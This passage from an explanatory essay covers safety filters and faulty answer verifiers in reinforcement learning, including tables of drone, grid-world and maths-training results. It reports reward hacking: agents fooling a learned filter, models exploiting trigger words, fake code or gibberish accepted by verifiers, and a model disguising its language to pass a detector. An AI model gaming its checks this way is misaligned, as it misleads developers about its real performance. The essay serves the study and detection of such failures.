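| No filter and no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the policy was almost useless without the filter. With a penalty of 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, but the standard deviation was 14 with it and 50 without it, so some unfiltered flights were much worse than average. All the policies broke the limits without the filter. The figure-eight path extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so a drone that followed it closely kept reaching the limits.

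A removal test can be misleading when the filter is wrong. Suppose the machine from the emissions example has a filter that caps its speed, and the same unit error makes the cap 0.6 instead of 0.3. Without a correction penalty, every proposed speed of 0.6 or more gives the same actual speed and reward, so training can leave the policy anywhere in that range. Switching off the filter would probably make the machine faster, and people would see that the policy depended on the cap.

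With a correction penalty, the policy learns to propose exactly 0.6, so the filter never has to intervene and switching it off changes nothing. This test would suggest that the agent has learned to respect the limit by itself, but the limit it has learned is the filter's incorrect one.

Correcting the cap to 0.3 would fix the emissions immediately in both cases, whatever the policy proposed. But the policy trained with a multiplier keeps running at 0.6 until someone retrains it with the corrected cost function.

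### When agents stay safer after removal

Another experiment seems to contradict the Snake results. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) used six grid-based tasks in which the agent sees only part of its situation. In one, the agent has to reach a door while avoiding a faster robot, and in another it has to get through a maze of traps. The agents learned for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, an algorithm that directly adjusts the policy towards higher reward.

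Carr and colleagues gave some agents a filter for only the first 1,000 episodes, then switched it off either suddenly or gradually, by applying it with decreasing probability. The table gives the number of safety violations across 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks. An agent can have at most one violation per episode.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
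|---|---|---|
| No filter | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Filter kept throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Filter switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Filter switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

In the grid tasks, earlier filtering clearly helped even after the filter was removed. The results most likely differ from Snake because these agents kept learning, whereas the Snake policies were frozen when they lost their filter. The grid agents could make mistakes, receive the penalties and change their behaviour.

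The sudden switch-off supports this explanation. The filter prevented any violations in the first 1,000 episodes, so all 1,867 must have happened in the last 4,000, a violation in about 47% of the episodes without a filter. These agents had also depended on the filter, and had to learn which actions were dangerous after it was gone. With the gradual switch-off, agents learned this from the occasional dangerous action that got through and was penalized, while the filter still protected them most of the time.

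The tasks also favoured filters because rewards were rare, and an agent that crashed early never found them. In the task with the faster robot, a random agent reached the door in about 1% of episodes without a filter and 8% with one. In the maze, a random agent crashed after about 12 steps without a filter, while a filtered one reached the exit after about 47 steps. Early filtering therefore gave the agent useful experience that it could keep. In Snake, by contrast, the unfiltered agent had no such difficulty and learned to win 87% of its games.

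The learning algorithms also differed, and neither study varied these factors one at a time. A direct test would be to keep training the Snake agents after removing their filter. If they then performed as well as the unfiltered agent, continued learning would explain most of the difference.

### Keeping the filter in place

Dependence on a filter may not matter if the filter never goes away. Oh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training and running a policy with the same filter costs nothing in long-run reward. Their proof concerns a *perfect* filter, which has two properties:

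- Whatever the agent proposes, the action that the filter lets through keeps the agent in a set of situations from which it can stay safe forever.
- If the proposed action already does this, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The best policy in the filtered environment earns the same reward as the best policy that is always safe. The filter never changes the safe policy's actions, so that policy earns the same reward with or without the filter, and the best policy in the filtered environment must earn at least as much. It can't earn more, because every policy in the filtered environment carries out only safe actions. The filtered environment is also an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, so an algorithm that reliably converges on such problems will converge here too.

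They tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks and five training runs for each method. In one task the car had to reach a goal among pillars, and in the other it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. One of their filters simulated the car's path to check that it could still stop safely. With this filter, the car committed no violations and earned at least as much reward as it did with two standard methods that had no filter.

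The benefit depends on training with the filter, and adding one afterwards can hurt performance. The drone policies trained without a filter or penalty had an average return of 222.1, which fell to 200.2 when the filter was added. Those trained with the filter averaged 214.1. *FAITH* (2026) similarly reports that a policy that did not train through the filter received less reward, because it had not adapted to the filter's corrections, and was also slightly less safe.

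Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in competition. Two simulated four-legged robots raced to opposite ends of a small field, and a robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Robots that trained and played with the same filter won 76.5% of their games and avoided violations in 90.0%. The best method without a filter won 56.0%. Adding the filter to the other methods after training made them safer but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. In a second game, with one attacker and one defender, adding it after training lowered the win rate of the strongest of these methods from 68.1% to 46.0%.

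These results respond well to the worry about dependent policies. They don't address the worry about wrong filters, because Oh and colleagues' theory and the related theory of Wu and colleagues both assume a perfect filter. Wu and colleagues describe guarantees for imperfect filters as an open question. Their own filter was a trained approximation, and about one game in ten still included a violation.

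"Perfect" also has a narrow meaning here, because the definition takes the list of failures as given. If the programmer writes the emissions limit as 0.6 instead of 0.3, a filter that enforces 0.6 exactly is still perfect. The theorem then guarantees that good training will find the best policy that complies with the wrong limit.

A safety filter that mistakenly blocks safe actions can rule out the best safe policy, and people can see the loss only by comparing the results with those of a better filter. If the filter mistakenly allows unsafe actions that earn more reward, training can lead the policy to take them.

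### Experiments with wrong filters

Few published experiments seem to train agents with a deliberately wrong cost limit or filter, although seeding such errors could directly measure the share that learned components hide. Existing studies mostly compare strict, permissive or approximate filters. Some still give useful evidence about which mistakes matter and which would show up in the scores.

Carr and colleagues proved that their kind of filter can tolerate certain mistakes in its model. The filter depends only on which events the model lists as possible, not on their probabilities. If the model gives the agent a 10% chance of slipping on a slippery floor, and the true chance is 30%, the filter stays the same. If the filter only has to avoid dangerous places, the model can even include events that never happen. But if the model leaves out slipping altogether, the guarantee fails.

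A filter with a risk threshold is more sensitive to an error in the coded slip chance. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and a certain step leads into lava only if the agent slips twice in a row. With a coded slip chance of 10%, the calculated risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the filter allows the step. But if the true slip chance is 30%, the risk is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, and the filter should have blocked it. Training would not discourage the step unless the agent's reward included a penalty for entering the lava.

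Oh and colleagues came closest to testing a faulty filter. They also used a filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, and it let some violations through because the estimate was sometimes wrong. In the goal task, agents with this filter earned almost exactly as much reward as agents with the filter that allowed no violations. The errors were visible only because the simulator counted collisions separately. In the circle task, agents with the faulty filter earned less, so the reward gave some sign of a difference but not of its cause.

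Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues knowingly used an inexact rule in their experiments with a real drone. Their filter needs an upper bound on the difference between the model's predictions and the drone's actual motion. The largest difference they measured was 0.1267, but there were many outliers, so they set the bound at 0.0515 (the average plus three standard deviations). The filter's guarantee therefore doesn't cover the outliers. During simulator training for these flights, the policies broke the limits in 2.7% to 11.9% of steps, compared with about 0.2% in the earlier simulations. The researchers had also softened the limits and added random noise, so the reduced bound may not be the main reason for the increase.

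In at least one known case, an agent defeated a flawed filter. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that made the filter allow actions it should have blocked. That filter was a trained model, and a hard-coded rule may be harder to exploit in this way. But the agent has the same incentive in both cases, because an action that a filter wrongly allows can earn reward that a correct filter would have prevented.

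## Answer checkers that make mistakes

Developers often train language models on mathematics and programming through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model answers a question, and a verifier gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. For mathematics, the verifier is usually a program that compares the final answer with an answer key. For programming, it runs the model's code on unit tests, which are sample inputs with known correct outputs. Some developers use a second language model as the verifier. Nobody writes that model's rules by hand, but it stays fixed while the first model trains, so its mistakes raise the same problems as mistakes in a hard-coded verifier.

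In the warehouse example, the robot avoided oil that was missing from its filter's map because the reward penalized falls separately. With an answer checker, the verdict is usually the whole reward, so the model has no other information about which answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier mistakes and concludes that the kind of mistake matters more than how often it happens.

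### From verdicts to training

A common training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with one another. Each answer gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

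Suppose the correct answer to a question is 1/2, and a model answers "1/2" three times and "0.5" once. All four answers are right, so a correct verifier gives each a reward of 1, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from this question. A verifier that only checks whether the text matches the key "1/2" gives rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the first three answers get an advantage of 0.58 and the last gets −1.73, which pushes the model away from writing "0.5".

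### Two error rates and a misleading curve

A verifier's *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and its *false-negative rate* is the share of right answers that it rejects. A useful summary is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

This is how much more likely a right answer is to earn the reward than a wrong one. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and a coin toss has a J of 0. If J is negative, wrong answers earn more than right ones. The average reward during training is

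average reward = false-positive rate + J × true accuracy

With 10% false positives and 30% false negatives, J is 0.6. If the model's true accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, the average reward rises from 40% (0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5) to 58% (0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8).

The training curve would show healthy progress and no sign of the bug. A perfect verifier would produce the same curve if the model really improved from 40% to 58%. The same curve would also appear if true accuracy fell from 50% to 40% while the false-positive rate climbed from 10% to 50%. The curve's ceiling doesn't help much either, because a model that got everything right would score 70% with this verifier, which looks like a model that can't solve the hardest 30% of the questions.

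Rad, Filom and colleagues used a mathematical model in *Rate or Fate?* to study when verifier errors only slow learning and when they reverse it. According to Gupta and Joshi, the theory predicts learning at a speed proportional to J when J is positive, aimless drift when it is zero, and collapse when it is negative. Experiments on programming tasks matched these predictions, but scores also depended on the type of error. At a J of 0.3, models scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

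### How often real verifiers are wrong

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured false negatives without anyone judging the answers. It rewrote correct answers in ways that can't change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection must be a mistake. Four configurations of widely used verifiers accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of these rewrites. The two lowest figures come from different settings of the same software library, and the two settings gave different results in 49.9% of cases.

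Most of these mistakes were trivial. In the configuration that accepted 79.9%, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. The figures don't predict how many right answers a real model would lose, because models don't produce every kind of rewrite equally often. Xin also scored each verifier only on the kinds of rewriting it was supposed to handle, so the four figures come from slightly different tests.

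The configuration that accepted 87.3% of right answers returned no verdict on the rest, so it never rejected a right answer. Because it allowed a relative error of 0.0001, it wrongly accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and none when the correct answer was smaller. Overall, it accepted 16.0% of off-by-one answers, a figure that doesn't reveal the threshold.

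Tests on real model outputs in mathematics gave similar results. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based verifiers on answers that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had also marked. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were right. But they rejected about 14% of right answers on average, and up to 22% on a harder dataset. They also rejected right answers more often when the answers came from stronger models.

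Language models used as verifiers tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. These rates give a J of about 0.90 for the rule-based verifier and about 0.50 for the language model.

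### The same task with different mistakes

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right. A systematic error depends on something else about the question or answer, such as its format, so a model may learn to cause or avoid it.

They added both kinds of error to a correct verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and trained two fairly small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. Both models initially answered roughly 20% of questions correctly. The table shows the percentage of new questions the models answered correctly after training, as marked by the correct verifier.

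| Error in the training verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects right answers that lack the marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
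| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and systematic false negatives cost Qwen at most 3.4 points. Systematic false positives cost it between 16 and 85 points.

### Random errors

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed every reward for a random 40% of them, so that wrong answers to those problems earned 1 and right answers earned 0. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to a peak of 72.02%. With correct rewards it peaked at 75.85%, so the model trained on faulty rewards improved about 95% as much. At 50% reversals, where J is zero, training collapsed.

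Some algebra from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, helps explain this tolerance. Reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage A. If this happens to a fraction p of groups, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 0.4, the average lesson is a fifth as strong as it should be but still points in the right direction. Over many questions, the reversed lessons largely cancel out. (The derivation is for GRPO. Lv and colleagues used another algorithm, PPO, so it applies to their result only loosely.)

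The model that reached 72.02% apparently had most of the mathematical ability already, so its score isn't evidence that a model can learn new mathematics from such poor feedback. When Lv and colleagues rewarded stock phrases such as "first, I need to" and never checked the answers, the same model peaked at 70.21%. Some Qwen models have improved even with completely random rewards.

Plesner and colleagues tested whole-group reversals on programming tasks with Qwen3 8B. At reversal rates up to 20%, the average score stayed within 1 point of the score without reversals. It was about 2 points lower at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%. The experiments were small, and the uncertainty range at 20% ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

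The harm also depends on how the errors cluster. Lv and colleagues reversed the checker's verdicts for whole questions because they expected reversing them for individual answers to do little harm. But Plesner and colleagues found that, at an error rate of 10%, reversing individual answers did more harm than reversing whole groups of answers. The best score was 0.900 without errors, 0.891 with whole groups reversed and 0.864 with individual answers reversed, although the last figure comes from only two training runs.

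A verifier can do more harm by misjudging one answer than by misjudging a whole group. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right. If the verifier marks them all wrong, every reward is 0 and every advantage stays at zero, so the error does no harm. If it marks only one wrong, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get 0.38, so training pushes strongly against a right answer. This happens more often as the model improves, because more groups consist entirely of right answers.

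The tolerance also depends heavily on the model. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell to zero, although J was still 0.4. In the table above, randomly rejecting half of all right answers lowered Qwen's score by 1.5 points and OLMo's by 13.5.

The training set-up matters too. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random reversals lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Those runs had a fixed length and a penalty for moving away from the original model, but no clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one update can change the model. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. The claim that random errors only slow learning therefore describes some models well but others poorly, especially when the amount of training is fixed.

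### Trigger words and near misses

Egashira and colleagues found that two verifiers with the same kind of flaw had very different effects on the models trained with them. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", models put the word at the start and then mostly reasoned correctly. When it accepted any answer containing "python", models wrote something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented output. One such answer gave about −33.05 for the example sum above, which equals 79.637.

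When every answer in a group contains the trigger word, all the rewards are 1 and all the advantages are zero, so learning stops or nearly stops. A model that exploits the checker by adding "Certainly" to otherwise good reasoning stays at whatever accuracy it has reached, while one that exploits it by switching to imaginary code keeps a habit that gives wrong answers.

Egashira and colleagues used a number they call *conditional advantage* to predict which of these happens. They took answers from the untrained model, calculated each answer's advantage under the correct verifier, and averaged the advantages of the answers that contain the trigger. For example, if two of four answers are right, the right ones have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. A trigger that appears in one right answer and both wrong ones has a conditional advantage of (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33.

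They then trained 51 models, each with a different three-word trigger. Three of these runs illustrate the pattern.

- "To the result" appeared in 12.1% of the untrained model's answers and had a conditional advantage of 0.27. The model used it while adding numbers correctly, and accuracy levelled off at 68%.
- "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The model started repeating its instructions instead of answering, and accuracy fell to 2%.
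- "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of answers and had a conditional advantage of −0.14. The phrase died out, and accuracy reached 89%.

A harmful trigger therefore seems to spread only if it is fairly common at the start. If it is rare, the model may learn to answer correctly first.

Accepting near misses has a milder effect, since getting close to the right answer is part of getting it right. With the 10% tolerance, the models soon came close enough for the verifier to accept almost everything, so becoming more accurate earned them little extra reward. The instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct stopped improving even with a tolerance of 0.0001, and larger tolerances made it worse. Xin found the same 0.0001 tolerance in one of the audited verifiers. The sums here have many digits, though, so this tolerance accepts many more wrong answers than it would in a task with small whole numbers.

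### Leaky unit tests

These triggers were artificial. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied errors that already existed in MBPP, a popular collection of short Python tasks. Each task has about three tests, so wrong programs can pass. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per task.

Zhang trained a small programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five random starting points. One version used the original tests and the other used only the extra ones. Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. On held-out tasks marked with the extra tests, the two versions differed by 0.20 points, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74.

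The false positives mostly inflated the score. They made up 8.82% of the programs that earned a reward, and their share didn't grow during training. It didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other small models either, although the evidence for one of them was weak. On the task where one kind of wrong program persisted most, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model doesn't seem to have been repeating a trick.

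The reward helps explain why. A wrong program that passes earns 1, the same as a right program, so training on a group that contains both doesn't favor the wrong one. A word like "python" works on every question, but a gap in one task's tests may not help on the next task. Still, in 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so training rewarded only programs that failed the extra tests.

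The result is closest to compliance. It is only weak evidence that leaky tests are harmless, because training improved the held-out scores by only 1.6 to 2.9 points in total, so there was little improvement for the leak to undo. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might also find weaknesses in the tests that these models didn't.

The extra tests also had faults. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. The rest included correct programs that a faulty extra test rejected and programs that failed tests with invalid inputs.

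Before training, Zhang also drew 16 programs per task from the model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts strongly predicted (correlation 0.80) where false positives earned rewards during training.

Errors in an answer key can do more damage when they match the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers in the key with wrong answers the model itself had given. The average loss across five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the key and 9.8 points when they replaced all of it. The model couldn't exploit these errors with a general trick, but they didn't cancel out like random ones, because each wrong answer was one the model already tended to give.

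### Learning around a verifier

False negatives can lead to something much closer to compensation. Egashira and colleagues built a verifier that rejected every answer in English, including correct ones. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, so the model had almost nothing to learn from. But Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved much as it would have with a correct verifier, only later. OLMo kept answering in English but inserted repeated words that caused the language detector to misidentify its answers.

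The errors based on the formula marker had a similar outcome. When the verifier rejected correct answers that contained the marker, the models stopped using it and lost only about half a point of accuracy. Gupta and Joshi mention a case outside the laboratory where models learned to put their answers in the LaTeX command \boxed{} so that a popular verifier, Math-Verify, would accept them.

In all these cases, the measured false-negative rate falls because the model stops writing the answers that the verifier wrongly rejects. By the end of training, the reward may closely match the true accuracy, leaving slow learning early in training as the only trace of the bug.

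The model can compensate without an independent signal because the faulty verifier still gives 1 to correct answers in Chinese and 0 to wrong ones. The model can therefore switch to Chinese and receive accurate feedback on its arithmetic. If the verifier rejected every answer in one area of mathematics, rewording would not help, and the model would learn nothing there. The gauge rule that always returned 0 had the same effect.

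Whether this counts as compensation also depends on what the developers wanted. Qwen's answers are right if the developers cared only about the number. But if they wanted explanations that English speakers can read, the model has followed a bad rule, and a test that checks only numbers would miss the problem.

One model's workaround for a bug also disabled a second bug. Egashira and colleagues combined the rule against English with the false reward for "Certainly", and had the verifier reject any answer to which both rules applied. Qwen switched to Chinese, so it rarely wrote "Certainly", and its training was only delayed. OLMo kept writing in English, and the same combination made its training collapse completely.

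Models don't fully learn to avoid the false negatives of ordinary verifiers, which are correct answers marked wrong. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which repairing natural false negatives raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46. A likely reason is that the model has no access to the answer key. It can learn never to end an answer with a full stop, but it can't reliably predict whether the key for a particular question has 1/2 or 0.5.

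### Does the kind of error matter more than the rate?

Egashira and colleagues took a verifier that accepted near misses and changed it to accept them only when they were too high, or only when they were too low. The new verifier made fewer mistakes, but the models trained with it were less accurate, especially OLMo. The one-sided reward probably pushed their answers consistently too high or too low.

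J measured before training can also be badly misleading. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers when about 80% of all answers were wrong, so the false-positive rate was at most 16% and J was at least 0.84. Accuracy still fell to 2%. The verifier that accepted a random half of wrong answers had a J of only 0.5, but it left both models above 80% accuracy.

The frequency of some errors still matters. When the "python" trigger worked every time, nonsense earned as much as a correct answer. When it worked 80% of the time, a correct answer earned more on average, and training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the trigger and did almost as well as with a correct verifier.

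The outcome also depends on what the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the bug that had ruined the other two models had no effect on it. A developer who tested the verifier with this model alone would have missed the bug.

Gupta and Joshi put it well when they say that the structure of a checker's errors decides the type of outcome, and the error rate decides how severe it is. But their evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The claim is also mainly about rates measured before training. In the runs with trigger words, the false-positive rate rose as the trigger spread, so measuring it again later would have revealed a problem. But it wouldn't have shown how serious the problem was, because the rate also approached 100% with the near-miss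 verifier, and the models trained with that verifier kept much of their accuracy.

### Comparing the reward with a trusted check

Huang and colleagues found that a more accurate verifier can be easier to exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a rule-based verifier, then added a small language model to reconsider answers the rules had rejected. An ordinary language model in this role raised the average benchmark score from 55.0 to 57.3. They then trained the small model specifically to judge answers. It made fewer mistakes on a fixed set of examples, but Qwen2.5-7B's best score when trained with it was only 55.6, and performance later collapsed.

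The training reward did not reveal the problem, because it went up. Huang and colleagues discovered the problem by having GPT-4o mark the model's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. For about 450 steps, GPT-4o's marks stayed close to the training reward. Then the reward rose sharply, and GPT-4o's marks eventually fell steeply. The model had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, and the specially trained verifier accepted these answers.

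A gap between the two scores needs careful reading. If a verifier's error rates stay constant,

reward − true accuracy = false-positive rate − (false-positive rate + false-negative rate) × true accuracy

In the example with 10% false positives and 30% false negatives, the reward is 10 points too low when accuracy is 50% and 22 points too low when it is 80%. The gap grows even though the verifier hasn't changed and the model isn't exploiting anything. At 25% accuracy, the two kinds of error cancel, so there is no gap. It is therefore better to compare the verdicts on each answer and calculate the two error rates separately.

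If the error rates are constant and J is positive, the reward and the true accuracy move in the same direction. So if the reward rises while the trusted score falls by more than random variation can explain, the error rates must have changed, probably because the model is exploiting the checker.

The trusted check has to be reliable on the strange answers that training can produce. GPT-4o agreed closely with people on 1,000 ordinary answers, but that is weak evidence of how it would mark gibberish. In this case the benchmark scores also fell, which supports GPT-4o's verdict. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which both the training verifier and the stronger model meant to check it wrongly accepted a model's answers.

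Developers can also use a trusted verifier for some of the training. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct verifier on one step in ten was enough to fix most of the damage from "Certainly" and from near misses, but preventing the "python" collapse required it on every other step. In most of these runs, the models kept writing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier eventually accepted nearly every answer, so almost all the useful feedback came from the steps with the correct one.

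## Language models that improve under random rewards

According to Rad and colleagues' theory, a model rewarded by coin toss should drift in no particular direction. But in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialized in mathematics, on such rewards for 300 steps, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewards from a correct verifier raised it by 29.1 points.

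### Five rewards for the same model

The experiments used GRPO with 16 answers to each training question, and only the reward changed between runs. The model started at 49.4%.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the \boxed{} command | 13.8 |

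For the wrong-answer reward, Shao and colleagues kept only the questions where the untrained model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. This reward still contains some information. They suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, and that the model had to produce a readable final answer to get the reward. Some of the "wrong" answers may also have been right. Gupta and Joshi report that in another study that built labels from a model's mistakes, 16.4% of the labels were correct.

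The improvement from coin-toss rewards is harder to explain. In GRPO, if most of the randomly rewarded answers are right, so are most of the penalized ones, and the two effects cancel on average. So the high share of right answers among those rewarded doesn't explain the improvement.

The probability of a random reward hardly mattered either. Shao and colleagues also tried 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, and the model eventually gained 15 to 20 points each time. At 0.001, fewer than 2% of the groups contain any reward, and the model learns nothing from the rest. When the probability was zero, the model didn't change.

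### Where the gain disappears

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiments on eight other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. The Llama and OLMo models usually stayed flat or got worse unless the reward was informative. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the contrast in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, where random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did little for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and eventually harmed it.

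The gain was also smaller on newer problems. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, which came out after all the models, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 questions, so the smaller changes may be noise.

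The size of the gain also depends on how researchers measure the starting score. When Shao and colleagues put a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text before each question, the untrained model's score rose from 49.4% to 68.8%, only 2 points below the score after training with coin-toss rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu include *Spurious Rewards* among the papers they criticize for low starting scores. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training.

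### What a rising score can hide

Suppose a team tests its reward function only by checking whether the benchmark score rises during training. With this model, random rewards would pass that test, producing almost three quarters of the gain from a perfect verifier. This is the most extreme masking of the cases here, because the reward function contains no information about the answers that a bug could damage.

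A plot of the training reward would expose the coin toss, which gives a reward half the time however good the model becomes. But some equally uninformative rewards would pass that check. For example, a bug might shuffle the verdicts in each batch, so that every answer receives another answer's verdict. The verdicts would then be practically unrelated to the answers they reward, but their average would still equal the model's true accuracy. If accuracy rose for any reason, the reward curve would rise with it and look normal.

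These improvements are not compensation, because training has no independent signal to correct the random rewards. Fixing the faulty adder made its network's score collapse, but a model trained on random rewards hasn't adapted to any particular error, so it would probably improve further if the rewards were made accurate.

Researchers disagree about what causes the gain. The main proposed explanations are a bias in the training algorithm, answers the model has memorized, and the strength of the model before training.

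### Clipping and existing habits

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. It had no way to run the code and made up the output. Even so, 60.9% of the answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for the others, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Training with rewards decided by coin toss raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

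If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the gain. This estimate is crude because the model may have used code on easier questions. Shao and colleagues attribute 58.3% of the gain, averaged over the different rewards, to questions where the model switched from words to code.

They also changed the habit directly. Making the model start every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training, but lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. Rewarding any answer that contained "python" also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models. The same bug ruined the arithmetic of two other models in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, so its effect depends heavily on whether the model's imaginary code tends to be right.

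Habits other than writing code are also useful. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from answers with code, the \boxed{} reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. Rewarding answers without long repetitions also helped the Qwen2.5-Math models.

Shao and colleagues point to clipping to explain why random rewards would strengthen a habit. In their experiments, clipping limited changes in the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) to 20% in either direction before the model generated new answers.

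Random rewards are equally likely to push a token's probability up or down. Once the probability has risen by more than 20%, clipping cancels further upward pushes but not downward ones, so the average push is downward. After a fall of more than 20%, the average push is upward. For a token that starts at 2%, these limits are 1.6% and 2.4%, and training can cross both. A token that starts at 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can't reach, so clipping can only correct it upward. Tokens that were already likely therefore tend to become more likely.

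When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model. Some runs still reached high scores, but others got worse. Two of their three ways of avoiding clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which may explain part of the difference. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the first version of the paper, but in the revised abstract of February 2026 they present clipping as the explanation and say that the gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

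*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) gives a similar theorem for clipped GRPO when every answer gets the same advantage, so the reward contains no information. Performance still improves if the model, compared with a fixed reference version, already favors better tokens more strongly than worse ones. The theorem shows that training can amplify this preference, but not that a particular model has it.

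### Evidence against clipping

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model with nearly the same settings and got the opposite result. Their runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping could get worse. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

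The calculation is less convincing than the experiment. Under random rewards, the ordinary signal points in a random direction at each step, so it largely cancels, while a bias accumulates. If all steps are the same length, a bias one-seventeenth the size of the signal catches up with it after about 17², or 289, steps. A small bias could therefore matter in a long training run, but it can't easily explain why the model improved without clipping.

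The variety of the model's answers consistently fell with clipping and rose without it. Scores could improve in both cases, so making the model more decisive can't be the whole explanation either.

### Memorized problems

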